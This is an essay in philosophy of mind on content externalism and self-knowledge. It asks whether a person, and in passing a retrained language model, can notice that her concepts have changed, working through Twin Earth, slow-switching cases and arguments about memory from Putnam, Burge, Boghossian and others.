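# Whether a Mind or a Model Can Notice That Its Own Concepts Have Changed

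## Concepts, their content, and what it takes to notice a change

What a person means by a word can change during her life, and philosophers of mind have disagreed since the 1980s about whether she can notice the change. For example, a retired teacher opens the diary she kept in her first year at work and finds the line "Essays outstanding: Miller, Price, Ward". She takes it for a list of her best pupils and is a little surprised to see Ward on it. Two lines down she reads "Miller's in at last" and realises that these were the essays she was still waiting for. In those days she hardly used "outstanding" in any other way. Now the word makes her think of excellence, and she doesn't remember the change. If she had not written the line about Miller, she would have closed the diary wrongly believing that Ward had been one of her best pupils, and would not have suspected that her use of the word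 had changed.

The teacher is invented, but real adults do change how they use and understand words. In *Semantic change in adults is not primarily a generational phenomenon*, Kamath, Yang and colleagues (2025) took about a hundred words whose meanings were shifting and sorted their uses by sense in 7.9 million speeches given to the US Congress between 1873 and 2010. Of the six members who used "outstanding" most often in the early and middle twentieth century, most came to use it less and less for "still remaining". Age generally made little difference. A speaker of sixty typically used a changing word the way a speaker of forty had used it about three years earlier. In *Semantic Representations Are Updated Across the Lifespan Reflecting Diachronic Language Change*, Cain and Ryskin (2025) had adults aged 18 to 33 and adults aged 63 to 92 rate how closely pairs of words were related. For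 words that had shifted between the 1950s and the 1990s, both groups placed the word nearer to its 1990s neighbours, and by almost the same margin. Cain and Ryskin conclude that later meanings have "largely replaced" the ones people learned early in life. That may be a little too strong, since the raters saw the words without any sentence around them, and an old sense could survive without showing up in such a test. Kamath and colleagues also allow that speakers may have had all the senses available throughout and come to have more occasion to use some of them. Neither study examined whether people noticed the changes in their own use or understanding of the words.

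A *concept* is what a thinker uses to sort things and think about them, and a word usually expresses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes it as a particular item in the mind that has a content and combines with other such items to form thoughts. Strictly speaking, the teacher never lost the concept of an overdue essay, but her word now expresses a different concept. Philosophers in this debate mostly ask about the concept a person expresses with a given word, and in that sense hers has changed.

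*Content* is what a thought, memory or experience is about and what it represents as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* gives the example of the belief that water is a liquid at room temperature. The belief's content is that a certain substance has a certain property, and the belief is true if the substance has that property. *Phenomenal character* is what it is like to have an experience, such as how red looks or how a stiff wrist aches.

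### Twin Earth and the sofa

*Content externalism* is the view that the content of a person's thoughts depends partly on their surroundings or their language community, whereas most people would probably say it depends only on what is inside them. The best-known argument for externalism, in Putnam's *Meaning and Reference* (1973), starts from two assumptions that he found in nearly every earlier theory of meaning. The first is that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning determines which things it applies to. Putnam argued that no notion of meaning could satisfy both.

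Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H2O but something with a long, complicated formula, which he shortened to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell it from water by looking or tasting, and the English speakers there call it "water". Suppose that in 1750, before chemists on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, an ordinary English speaker named Oscar has an exact double on Twin Earth. The two have the same beliefs about "water", the same feelings and the same inner monologue, yet Oscar's word refers to H2O and his double's refers to XYZ. If meaning determines reference, their words differ in meaning even though their psychological states are alike. Psychological state therefore can't determine meaning, which Putnam summarized as "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

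On Putnam's account, Oscar's word "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750, even though he would have called a glass of it "water". Putnam argues that a speaker who points to a glass and says "this is water" means by the word whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff that she and her neighbours call by that name. Chemists may take a long time to find out which liquids are the same. Oscar would therefore have been wrong to call XYZ "water". English speakers in 1850 would have known better, but on Putnam's account they meant exactly what he had meant by the word.

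The Twin Earth example has weaknesses. People are largely water, so Oscar could not have an exact double made with XYZ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Putnam's parallel story about aluminium and molybdenum avoids this problem. A preprint, *Externalism without Essentialism*, argues that the verdict on Twin Earth depends on believing that substances have hidden essences, and that scientific classification does not support this belief. Another of Putnam's examples does not require a second planet. He could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" applied only to elms because some people in his community could tell them apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour.

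Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to thoughts and from chemistry to social convention. The central case in his *Individualism and the mental* (1979) is a patient who has many true beliefs about his arthritis and one false one, that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man with the same physical history, the same pains and the same words running through his head, but in a community where doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments too. Burge argues that the word does not mean arthritis there and that the patient has no other word that does, so he does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He believes something else, which may well be true.

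The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) gives a version about sofas. Oscar's community does not count a broad, overstuffed armchair as a sofa, but his double's community does. When each says that sofas are delightful, only the double's thought includes such armchairs, although the two men are internally identical. Sawyer's *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism* (2003) describes a different sofa case, from Burge. A man who knows what people call sofas comes to suspect that they are really works of art or religious objects. His double has the same suspicion in a place where the sofa-shaped things are works of art and would collapse if someone sat on them. Neither man is ignorant of a definition, so externalists need not rely on examples of people who have only partly learned a word.

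Internalists reject these verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gabriel Segal finds it odd to credit someone with the concept of arthritis when he thinks it can occur in the thigh. Segal would rather say that the patient has a different concept and attaches the wrong word to it. He also notes that people reason with and act on concepts like those of ghosts and phlogiston, although neither exists, which suggests that content depends less on surroundings than Putnam thought. Other philosophers accept the verdicts but add a second kind of content, *narrow content*, which a thinker's internal make-up completely determines and any exact double must therefore share. Jerry Fodor argued that psychology needs narrow content because Oscar and his double reach for the tap in the same way, and the explanation should be something they have in common. Burge replied that a cause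 can act locally even if we can identify its kind only by reference to the surroundings. If there is narrow content, part of what Oscar thinks could not change without some change inside him, so the puzzle about noticing applies only to the rest.

### Four kinds of change

Here, "the same inside" means alike in body and brain. It cannot mean alike in thought. A review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Putnam's slogan is misleading on this point, since for Burge the two doubles' thoughts differ, and thoughts are in the head if anything is.

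In a *change of reference*, a concept comes to be about something else. "Chicory" and "endive", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, swap meanings between American and British English, and an untrained eater cannot tell the two leaves apart. Suppose an American moves to Britain, never learns of the swap, and spends twenty years buying "chicory" and talking about it with her neighbours. Plausibly, she ends up using the word to think about the leaf the British call "chicory". Philosophers call this gradual, unwitting change *slow switching*. Her brain has also changed over those years, but that need not be why her concept now refers to a different leaf. A double with the same brain and sensations, living where the word had kept its American meaning, would still be thinking about the leaf Americans call "chicory".

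In a *change of application*, the thinker comes to sort the same cases differently. Suppose a furniture buyer starts calling overstuffed armchairs "sofas", which she used to refuse to do, while everyone around her uses the word as before. Sawyer would say that she still has the concept of a sofa but now grasps it only partly. On this view, her word still refers to sofas, and she has begun to apply it mistakenly. Something internal to her has changed, because her disposition to sort things is a fact about her. Reference and application can also change together, as they did for the teacher with the diary.

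It is not always easy to tell whether a concept has changed or only the theory about it. Åsa Wikforss, whose objection Sawyer discusses, suggested that Burge's two communities might share one concept of arthritis and hold different theories about the disease. The second community might be the first one a few decades later, after its doctors had discovered that arthritis can attack ligaments. Sawyer answers that Burge is entitled to stipulate that "arthritis" correctly applies to joints only, and that Wikforss has confused what the speakers can tell with what is actually so. This seems right as a defence of Burge, but real speakers have no author to stipulate what their words apply to. Someone who finds that she now sorts cases differently still has to work out whether she means something new or has learned more about the same thing.

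In a *change of internal code*, different internal states come to carry the same content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a content from its vehicle, the thing in the head that carries it, and the vehicle could change alone. The brain activity behind a man's thoughts about water might look nothing like it did thirty years earlier, even though he still thinks about the same liquid and picks out the same glasses of water. What he thinks has not changed, so he has no change to notice there, and a scientist who compared brain scans from the two ages would be wrong to infer from the mismatch alone that his concept had changed.

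A *change of phenomenal character* alters what an experience is like. Burge rules out such a change in his arthritis case by stipulating that the patient's experience feels the same in both communities. But suppose that ripe tomatoes slowly came to look to someone the way limes once did, while he went on calling them red and picking the ripe ones. If the brain alone fixes how a colour looks, his brain must have changed. *Representationalism* is the view that the content of an experience fixes its phenomenal character, or is the very same thing. A representationalist who is also an externalist about the content of experience has to allow that the look of red could change in someone whose body and brain stayed the same. Ned Block devised Inverted Earth, a planet with reversed colours, to challenge that combination of views.

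### What noticing requires

The teacher noticed the change because she could compare her present state, her current understanding of "outstanding", with a *record* of her earlier one. A record is anything that carries information about an earlier state, such as a memory, a note, a stored sample or a saved internal state. Her way of comparing the two did not depend on what had changed, since she could tell from "in at last" what the list was for without relying on the word "outstanding". She then judged that she used to mean something else by the word, and she could report that judgement to other people.

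The comparison is the requirement whose failure is hardest to notice. With only the list of names, the teacher would still have had an intact record in her own handwriting, but she would have read it with her new concept and found nothing wrong. Similarly, a tape measure that shrinks at the same rate as a plank won't show that the plank has shrunk. The meanings of "in" and "at last" could also have drifted over the years, as long as they did not drift together with "outstanding" in a way that hid the mismatch.

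Noticing that a concept has changed takes more than encountering a mismatch. The teacher wondered about Ward's name on the list, but she could have left it at that, or decided that she had forgotten how good Ward was. To notice the change, she had to trace the mismatch to her own use of a word, even though a memory error or a slip of the pen would have explained it about as well.

She also had to read a diary, so her discovery differs from what philosophers call *armchair knowledge*, which is knowledge of one's own thoughts gained without investigating the world. The ordinary example is knowing what one is currently thinking. Bar-On's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes someone who stares at a glass and thinks that there is water in it. This person may be wrong about the glass, but can surely know that this is what they are thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains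 Burge's later argument that some such judgements cannot be wrong. To judge "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet", one has to think that water is wet, so the judgement makes itself true.

*Comparative knowledge* is knowing whether a present thought has the same content as an earlier or an alternative one. A judgement that makes itself true cannot supply it. Suppose that Oscar has lived on Twin Earth, without knowing it, long enough for his word "water" to have taken on its local meaning. When he makes the judgement again in the same words, it is about XYZ, and it is again true. The judgement is secure because it would be true whichever liquid he had in mind, but for the same reason he cannot learn from it that the liquid has changed.

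Some philosophers think that if we lack comparative knowledge of our thoughts, we also lack ordinary knowledge of what we are thinking. Jackman quotes an argument for this from Anthony Brueckner. To know that I am thinking about dripping water, I must also know that I am not thinking about dripping "twater" (the Twin Earth liquid). But if I had been on Twin Earth thinking about twater, everything would have seemed the same to me. So I do not know that I am not thinking about twater, and therefore I do not know what I am thinking. The step from "things would have seemed the same" to "I do not know" is questionable, because people ordinarily count as knowing many things without being able to rule out every look-alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, externalists who want to keep armchair knowledge usually concede that it does not extend to comparisons between water thoughts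 and their Twin Earth counterparts.

The teacher's case supports the distinction. She knows what she means by "outstanding" today, and in her first year of teaching she knew what she meant by it then, but she could know both without knowing that the two meanings differed. So the question is which thinkers still have an unaffected record and an unaffected way of reading it after which of the four changes, and whether they can use these to reach a correct judgement by reflection alone. The question is first about people, but it also arises for a language model that its developer retrains while people are using it.

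## Moving unawares to a place where a word means something else

Burge described slow switching in *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* (1988) because it looked like a problem for his own view, one he thought he could answer. The following example of the case uses one traveller and invented dates.

On the evening of 3 March 1986, Nora fills a glass at her kitchen tap on Earth, thinks that the water is cold and goes to bed. Her word "water" refers to H2O. While she sleeps, someone moves her to an identical house on Twin Earth and brings her double to Earth, so nobody misses either of them.

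On the morning of 4 March she fills another glass, this time with XYZ, and says "That's water". Her statement is false because she is still talking about the liquid she grew up with, which isn't in the glass. Gibbons (1996), in *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*, also judges the statement false at this point in his own version of the story. If her abductors returned her the same week, her thoughts would have kept their old content throughout. Mulnix, in *Semantic Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Slow Switching*, calls this quick switching.

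Nora's abductors never come back. For twenty years she drinks XYZ and talks about it with neighbours who have only ever used "water" for XYZ. By March 2006, XYZ has prompted almost all her uses of the word since the move, and the people she would ask about it all come from Twin Earth. Externalists conclude that her word, and the concept it expresses, now refer to XYZ, so she is right when she fills a glass with it and says "That's water". No particular day stands out as the one when the reference changed.

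Now suppose that in 2006 she sits in her armchair and asks herself whether "water" has changed its meaning for her. She can think about how water tastes, what it is good for and how she would explain it to a child. But she would have found anything she finds this way even if she had never left Earth, since the two liquids taste alike and people on both planets talk about them alike. To tell whether she had moved, she would need to know the chemistry of what comes out of her taps. Externalism creates this difficulty by making the content of her thought depend on something she cannot learn by reflection. An internalist can say that the move did not change the content of her thoughts, so there was no change for her to notice.

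Philosophers disagree about whether Nora's new concept has replaced her old one or been added to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* calls these readings "conceptual replacement" and "conceptual addition". Gibbons prefers addition, because it is easy to see how contact with a new substance could give someone a concept but hard to see how it could take one away. If Nora has both concepts, something must determine which liquid she is thinking about when she thinks "water is wet", and Paul Boghossian's *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989) leaves open what that is. It can't be where she is at that moment, because then a quick switch would have been enough to change her thoughts. Boghossian finds addition more interesting but uses replacement in his own account to keep it simple. On either reading, Nora cannot tell by reflection alone which concept she is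 using.

### From "she cannot tell" to "she does not know"

Brueckner's argument about dripping water applies to Nora in 2006. Everything would have seemed the same to her if her thought had been about H2O, so, according to the argument, she does not know by reflection alone what she is thinking. This assumes that she can know what she is thinking only if she can tell which of the two thoughts she is having. Externalists have to accept that she can't tell, so they usually question whether she needs to. Boghossian calls an argument of this kind "too swift". Someone can know by looking that he has a dime in his hand, even if he has not checked the neighbourhood for counterfeit money and could not tell a real dime from every imaginable fake.

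In Boghossian's slower version, the abductors carry the traveller back and forth between the planets, leaving her each time long enough to acquire the local concepts. It is now a real danger that her thought is the one she would have on the other planet. When a lot of counterfeit money is circulating, a man has to rule out that his coin is fake before he knows it is a dime, even if he is unaware of the counterfeits. Boghossian argues that the traveller likewise has to rule out the other thought, even if she has never heard of the other planet. She could do that only by reasoning from facts about her surroundings, which she doesn't have.

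Boghossian also has a more general reason for doubting that anyone could know her thoughts by looking inwards. If five-cent and ten-cent coins were alike in metal, size and design and differed only in the mint that struck them, nobody could tell what a coin was worth by inspecting it, because its value would depend on where it came from. Likewise, if the content of a thought depends on the thinker's relations to her surroundings, inspecting the thought will not reveal its content. Boghossian does not assume that people must know everything that makes their thoughts what they are, since he grants that one can see that a coin is round without knowing how its molecules are arranged. He presents the argument as a paradox, in which premises that seem acceptable lead to the conclusion that we do not know our own minds, which he thinks nobody can accept.

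### Judgements that make themselves true

Burge agrees that we do not know our thoughts by observing them. His answer rests on what he calls *basic self-knowledge*, judgements that make themselves true, such as "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet". Nora's judgement is true in both 1986 and 2006, although by 2006 it is about a different liquid. She uses the thought itself, rather than a separately chosen description, to say what she is thinking, so whatever gives the thought its content gives the same content to what she says about it. Burge writes that on both planets the person is "right and as fully justified as ever".

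In Burge's claim, "thinking" means only having a content in mind, so Nora could truly make the judgement while believing that water is not wet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a person can make an infallible judgement and still have doubts. Burge also compares self-knowledge with perception. A person can see a tree without knowing any optics, and the lecture notes *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004) quote him as calling it "a fundamental mistake" to think that people must know what makes perceptual knowledge possible before they can have any.

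Boghossian objects that very little self-knowledge consists of judgements that make themselves true. If Nora judges that she wants a holiday or fears the dentist, her judgement does not make it so, and she could be wrong. Yet people ordinarily know such things about themselves without gathering evidence. Even a judgement about a passing thought makes itself true only if the two happen together. If Nora judges "I just now thought that it would rain", she could be wrong, since she can make that judgement without having had the earlier thought. Boghossian regards knowing what one has just thought as the central case of self-knowledge, and Burge's account does not explain it. Boghossian also doubts that Burge's judgements amount to knowledge at all, because the traveller will be unable to say later which thought she had, though that argument depends on how memory works.

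Gibbons proposes that a conscious thought causes a belief that one is having it and passes its content on to that belief. He compares this to someone walking around a kitchen in search of water. The walking counts as looking for water because thoughts about water caused it, and the person does not have to inspect those thoughts to make sure. Similarly, if a thought about XYZ causes Nora's belief about what she is thinking, the belief ascribes a thought about XYZ, and she has nothing to check. A cause can come a moment before its effect, so this account could also cover the thought she has just had. Gibbons admits that the account is incomplete, because he cannot say exactly which causal routes pass content on, or how people know that they believe something as opposed to wanting it.

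Boghossian also thinks that self-knowledge generally seems to be an achievement. People can pay more or less attention to their thoughts, adults are better than children at reporting them, and everyone sometimes gets them wrong. He argues that we would not expect these differences if we knew our thoughts without evidence. *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* objects that Boghossian's paper gives little support for assuming that knowledge without evidence would have to be complete and free of error. The objection seems fair. Burge can also accept that people often misjudge their fears and desires while insisting that they cannot misjudge a thought they are using in the judgement itself.

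Burge's account may still seem to give Nora too little self-knowledge. Boghossian mentions "I am here now" as another judgement that is true whenever someone thinks it. A passenger who wakes on a night train can correctly judge this without knowing which town she is passing. Parent's *Externalism and "knowing what" one thinks* (2015) argues that accounts like Burge's show how a person can know that she is thinking "water is wet", but do not yet show how she can know the content of that thought. Yet Nora is better off than the passenger in one respect, because she can reason with her thought and act on it as well as any of her neighbours can, while the passenger cannot tell when to get off.

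### When the other thought is a real possibility

In *Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Skepticism* (1994), Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens conceded that if externalism is true, people lack comparative knowledge of what they think. Nora cannot know by reflection alone that her thought in 2006 differs in content from the one she had in 1986, or from the one she would be having if she had stayed on Earth. Falvey and Owens denied that she therefore fails to know what she is thinking now. Owens had also argued that we have independent reasons to doubt that people have such comparative knowledge. The concession matters more to whether Nora can notice the change than the knowledge Falvey and Owens defend, because noticing a change requires comparing.

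Other defenders of externalism argue that to know something, a person has to rule out only the *relevant alternatives*. A woman driving through the countryside can know by looking that there is a barn in a field, even though she could not tell it from a painted façade, because façades are usually not relevant. In a county full of barn façades, she would not know this by looking, even if she were facing the one real barn. In 1992 Ted Warfield applied this view to slow switching. He argued that most of us have not been moved to another planet, so we do not need to rule that out to know our own thoughts.

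This defence does not cover Boghossian's traveller, for whom the other thought is a relevant alternative. Warfield replied that if she lacks armchair knowledge of her thoughts, this shows only that externalism does not guarantee such knowledge to everyone, whereas its critics need to show that it rules out such knowledge for people whose surroundings have stayed the same.

Peter Ludlow replied in 1995 that such switches happen in ordinary life, without abductors. His examples include an American who takes her word "chicory" to Britain, where it means something else. A philosopher who moves to a new circle of colleagues may find them using "pragmatism" for a different doctrine that looks much the same. If people move between such groups all the time, the danger extends to concepts that have not changed, just as a shopkeeper in a country full of counterfeit coins has to worry about fakes even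 on a day when all the coins in her till are real.

Jackman's *Deference and Self-Knowledge* reports further examples that Keith Butler took from shopping. In one, a company's European cola differs slightly from its American cola, and a woman has spent years drinking both without noticing. Butler argued that externalism implies she has two concepts that she cannot tell apart. Jackman replies that the name of a cola refers to what a certain company makes, whatever the recipe, so she has had one concept all along. He also doubts that a stay in England is enough to change what an American means by "chicory". If the American would stop deferring to the English about the word as soon as she learned that they use it differently, her willingness to defer may not count for much. Years of talking about "chicory" only in England could be enough to change what she means.

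These replies suggest that switches are rarer than Ludlow and Butler claimed, but they do not show how rare. Defenders of externalism can add that brief moves between groups are quick switches, which most externalists think leave content unchanged. Warfield argued in 1997 that even frequent slow switches would not make externalism incompatible with self-knowledge, because there could still be a possible world where externalism is true and people know their own minds. He is right that the two would not be strictly incompatible. But Ludlow answered that it would be troubling enough if they could not both hold in the actual world, which is the world most people have in mind when they ask whether they know their own minds.

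Jackman's more important argument is that internalists have the same problem. He returns to Burge's arthritis patient, whom he calls Bert, just after the doctor has corrected him. Internalists typically say that Bert's concept has changed, because his old one covered ailments of the thigh. Bert says he used to believe, falsely, that he had arthritis in his thigh. If the internalists are right, he has misidentified his earlier belief, which was true, and has not noticed that his concept changed. People accept corrections from experts much more often than they move unawares to places where words have other meanings, so on the internalist view unnoticed changes should be very common. Internalists sometimes reply that someone like Bert does not really think his old belief was false, and has only adopted a more convenient way of talking. Jackman finds this psychologically implausible. He also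 thinks externalists can explain Nora's mistake better than internalists can explain Bert's, because she is ignorant of a fact about her surroundings, whereas Bert, after the correction, need not be wrong about anything around him.

### Whether she has to be able to tell

Some externalists argue that Nora knows what she is thinking even if switches are a relevant alternative. According to Falvey and Owens, the driver in the county of façades does not know that she is looking at a barn because, if someone had put a façade in its place, she would still have mistakenly believed that it was a barn. But if Nora had been thinking about H2O instead of XYZ, she would have correctly ascribed to herself a thought about H2O. So her inability to tell the two thoughts apart does not lead her into error about which one she is having.

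The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Jessica Brown's *Anti-Individualism and Knowledge* (2004) among the works that question whether a relevant alternative must deprive the thinker of armchair knowledge. If these works are right, a person can know what she is thinking even if she cannot tell that thought from a relevant alternative. *The Epistemological Bases of the Slow Switching Argument* raises the more basic objection that it is unclear which principle about knowledge the argument relies on. It examines two candidates from earlier discussions and rejects both as implausible.

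Mulnix defends a stricter view of justification, on which whatever inside a person justifies her true belief about her thoughts must not be something that would equally accompany a false one. Thinking about XYZ is the same for Nora, from the inside, as thinking about H2O would be, so her internal state seems to fail this test. Mulnix concludes that externalism is incompatible with most robust accounts of self-knowledge. Falvey and Owens have a good answer for present-tense judgements, since the false belief that the test is meant to exclude never arises. But they have no such answer if Nora judges that she means the same by "water" as she did in 1986, because that belief is false and would feel just as secure if it were true.

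Sanford Goldberg thinks the defence based on relevant alternatives is incomplete, even if rare switches are harmless. Descartes supposed that he could know what he was thinking even if a demon were deceiving him about everything else. If Nora would lose this knowledge as soon as a switch became a relevant alternative, her knowledge of her own mind depends on her surroundings in a way Descartes did not expect. Parent answers that whether someone "knows what she thinks" depends on the purpose of the question. "I am thinking that water is wet" is enough if a sceptic asks Nora for one judgement that is certainly true, but not if the purpose is to find out which liquid she has in mind.

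Goldberg also asked what happens when the traveller learns about the switches. Suppose that in 2007 someone tells Nora that she used to live on one planet and now lives on the other, but not which is which. She thinks "I am thinking that water is scrumptious", and the judgement is true, as before. But now she knows that it has two possible interpretations, and she cannot tell which is correct. Goldberg proposed that someone in this position does not know the content of her own thought. He needed no premise about memory, because Nora's difficulty is about what she is thinking at that moment.

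Brueckner replied that Nora still lacks only comparative knowledge. Goldberg answered that the usual appeal to relevant alternatives can't help her here, because she knows that the alternative is relevant. His result is odd, since Nora seems to lose knowledge of her own mind by learning a truth. People can lose knowledge in this way, as when a driver hears about the façades and no longer knows that she is looking at a barn. The driver can still say "it looks like a barn", but Nora has no safer way to say what she is thinking, because any word she used in place of "water" for the same liquid might also have changed its meaning. Goldberg claimed only that externalism deprives people of armchair self-knowledge in cases like hers. Nora also learned about the switch from someone else's testimony, not from the armchair.

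### Ebbs and Brueckner on stating the argument

Gary Ebbs objected in 1996 that nobody can consistently use the slow-switching argument to show that she lacks knowledge of her own thoughts. A sceptic who wants to draw a general conclusion has to treat a switch as a relevant alternative in her own case. She then needs to say three things about herself:

- If I am on Twin Earth, my sentence "water is scrumptious" expresses the thought that twin water is scrumptious.
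- If I am on Earth, my sentence "water is scrumptious" expresses the thought that water is scrumptious.
- I cannot know from the armchair which of these thoughts my sentence expresses.

But she uses the words "water is scrumptious" to state what her sentence expresses on Earth. If she does not know what thought those words express, she does not know what she is claiming about Earth either, so she can hardly be justified in claiming it.

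Brueckner answered in 1997 that she can know the claim is true without knowing exactly what it says. Whatever "water" refers to, it seems a speaker can safely say that her sentence "water is scrumptious" expresses the thought that water is scrumptious. Ebbs responded by describing a strange world in which the claim about Earth is false. The speaker lives among lakes of H2O and uses "water" to refer to it, but people there use the name "Earth" for Twin Earth. When she makes the claim, she is saying that if she is on Twin Earth, her sentence expresses a thought about H2O. That is false, since on Twin Earth it would express a thought about XYZ. The sceptic cannot rule out that her own world is like this without investigating it empirically.

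Brueckner then restated the argument as a dilemma. If the sentence expresses the thought the sceptic believes it expresses, her claim about Earth is true and the original argument stands. If it does not, she has a false belief about what she is thinking, so she does not know what she is thinking. Either way, her self-knowledge is in doubt. Ebbs replied in *Debating Self-Knowledge* (2012), published with Brueckner, that the sceptic needs the claim about Earth to justify her belief that her sentence might express more than one thought. Once she admits that the claim may be false, she loses her reason for thinking that she cannot tell which thought she is having.

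Ebbs may well be right that a sceptic cannot comfortably put herself in Nora's place and argue from there. But this does not help Nora. An observer who takes for granted that she herself is on Earth can describe Nora's twenty years from outside, and can say that Nora failed to notice the change without making any doubtful claim about her own words.

Burge and Boghossian agree that, given externalism, Nora would be wrong if someone asked her in 2006 whether she had ever used "water" for a different liquid, because she would say no. Burge thinks she knew what she was thinking on each occasion, though she may need to learn about her past surroundings before she can answer the question. Boghossian sees her ignorance as evidence that she may never have known what she was thinking. According to *Content and Justification*, a review of his collected papers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he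 still held that we do not satisfactorily understand how people could know their own minds if externalism is true. *Why Privileged Self-Knowledge and Content Externalism are Compatible* (Gallegos 2015) argues that many philosophers have found ways to block the slow-switching argument but have neglected Boghossian's question about what makes such self-knowledge possible.

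## Whether memory keeps the old content

Nora cannot tell by examining her present thought whether "water" has changed its meaning for her, but she could try comparing that thought with a memory. In March 2006 she remembers filling a glass at her kitchen tap on 3 March 1986 and thinking that the water was cold. Her memory is as good as anyone's, but whether it can help her depends on what it is about. She may be remembering a thought about H2O, which was in the glass that evening, or she may now attribute to her earlier self a thought about XYZ, which she has been drinking ever since. Externalists disagree about which.

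### Boghossian's memory argument

The dispute goes back to an argument against Burge in Boghossian's *Content and Self-Knowledge*. Boghossian used the replacement reading, on which Nora has lost her old concept of water by 2006. Peter Ludlow later put the argument into numbered steps, and Kraay (2002), in *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge*, went through the replies to it. Suppose that in 1986 Nora thought that the water was cold and also judged that she was thinking so. Applied to her, the argument is:

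1. If Nora forgot nothing between 1986 and 2006, then she still knows in 2006 whatever she knew in 1986.
2. She forgot nothing.
3. She does not know in 2006 that she was thinking in 1986 that the water was cold.
4. So she did not know it in 1986 either.

*Deference and Self-Knowledge* quotes Boghossian calling step 1 "a platitude about memory and knowledge". Step 2 is a stipulation, since nothing in the story has damaged Nora's memory. His reason for step 3 is that her judgement made itself true only while she was having the thought, so it can't help her twenty years later. Without her old concept, she can't even form a true belief about what she thought. He concludes that Burge's judgements were not knowledge even when they were made.

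It would be strange for this conclusion to depend on the abduction. If Nora had not been abducted, she would have kept her concept, and the argument would not have applied to her. De Sá Pereira (2016), in *A Defense of Presentist Externalism*, calls it Orwellian to let later events decide what someone knew earlier. Boghossian can avoid this objection by saying that nobody has such knowledge, whether or not they are moved, and that Nora's case only reveals the lack. But then his conclusion about everyone rests on three claims about Nora's memory, and philosophers have rejected each of them.

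### Losing knowledge without forgetting

The supposed platitude in step 1 leaves out ways of losing knowledge other than forgetting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brueckner and Burge made this objection. The driver who enters the county of barn façades can lose knowledge while forgetting nothing. Nora could likewise have known her thought in 1986 and lost that knowledge through the move. A defender of the argument might stipulate that Nora meets every condition for knowing something by memory. Brueckner replied that this stipulation contradicts the rest of the story, because a slow switch is the kind of event that would stop her from meeting those conditions.

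Brueckner also described a traveller who loses the concept of chicory in one switch and regains it in a later one. She says she remembers having thought that chicory is bitter, and she did once think so. Brueckner accepted that this is a memory but denied that it is knowledge, since she cannot rule out having switched again. Kraay doubts that it is even a memory, because she has lost and regained the concept and has the right one when she speaks only by luck. Her statement lacks the causal connection to the past that distinguishes remembering something from happening to say something true about it.

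Philosophers also disagree outside this debate about whether a person can remember something without knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* lists Norman Malcolm and Timothy Williamson among those who hold that remembering requires knowing. Sven Bernecker denies this, and *Remembering Entails Knowing* defends the requirement against him. De Sá Pereira sides with Bernecker, on the grounds that people can remember a truth they no longer have any reason to believe.

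Bernecker also noticed that the memory argument does not need the word "know". In this version, if Nora forgot nothing, she can still represent whatever she once represented. It would follow that she never had her old thought, because she can't represent it in 2006. Bernecker summed up the result as "What cannot be remembered wasn't thought." Hardly anyone could accept that, since Nora plainly had some thought about the liquid in her glass. Bernecker located the mistake in the notion of forgetting.

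Brueckner had already argued that step 2 is false. He counted Nora as forgetting because in 2006 she applies the wrong concept to her old thought and lacks the right one. Kraay objects that forgetting is only one kind of memory failure. We would not say that a patient had "forgotten" his past if a surgeon had botched his brain surgery. Lecture slides from MIT suggest that the word doesn't matter much, because the traveller loses some information whatever we call it.

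Bernecker's distinction between two kinds of forgetting explains why the argument seemed convincing. In *narrow forgetting*, a person loses information because of something that happens in her brain. In *wide forgetting*, a change in her surroundings replaces a concept she would have needed. Nora has forgotten nothing in the narrow sense, so step 2 seems true. But step 1 is plausible only if "forgets nothing" also rules out wide forgetting, so no single sense makes both steps true. This is a good answer to Boghossian, but it means that Nora can lose a memory without any damage to her brain and without the familiar experience of trying to recall something and failing.

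### Tye's gin and Heal's reply

Bernecker's answer leaves open what Nora is doing in 2006 when she seems to remember her thought. Ludlow, Michael Tye and, in his early work, Bernecker held that a person's surroundings at the time of recall determine what a memory is about. On this view, sometimes called *presentist externalism*, Nora now seems to remember thinking that XYZ was cold. Ludlow and Tye thought that externalists could hardly avoid it. If two people who are the same inside can have different thoughts because they live among different liquids, it seems they can have different memories for the same reason.

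Tye supported the view in 1998 with an ordinary remark. Suppose Nora says after twenty years on Twin Earth that water is the only thing she now drinks, but that many years ago she drank "water fortified by gin". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the reasoning:

1. In the first half of the remark, "water" refers to XYZ, because she is talking about what she drinks now.
2. She is comparing her present habits with her past ones, so "water" refers to the same liquid in both halves.
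3. So in the second half, where she is reporting a memory, "water" refers to XYZ too.

In a reply published with Tye's paper, Heal (1998) reversed the argument. In the second half of the remark, Nora is remembering what she drank on Earth, so "water" refers to H2O there. Since the word refers to the same liquid in both halves, it also refers to H2O in the first half. Heal thought that either interpretation could be better, depending on why someone is interpreting the remark.

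Both arguments depend on the assumption that Nora is talking about one liquid throughout. She believes she is, but she would believe this even if the word's reference had changed halfway through the sentence. Anyone who thinks she has acquired a second concept without losing the first can reject that assumption, and then neither argument supports its conclusion.

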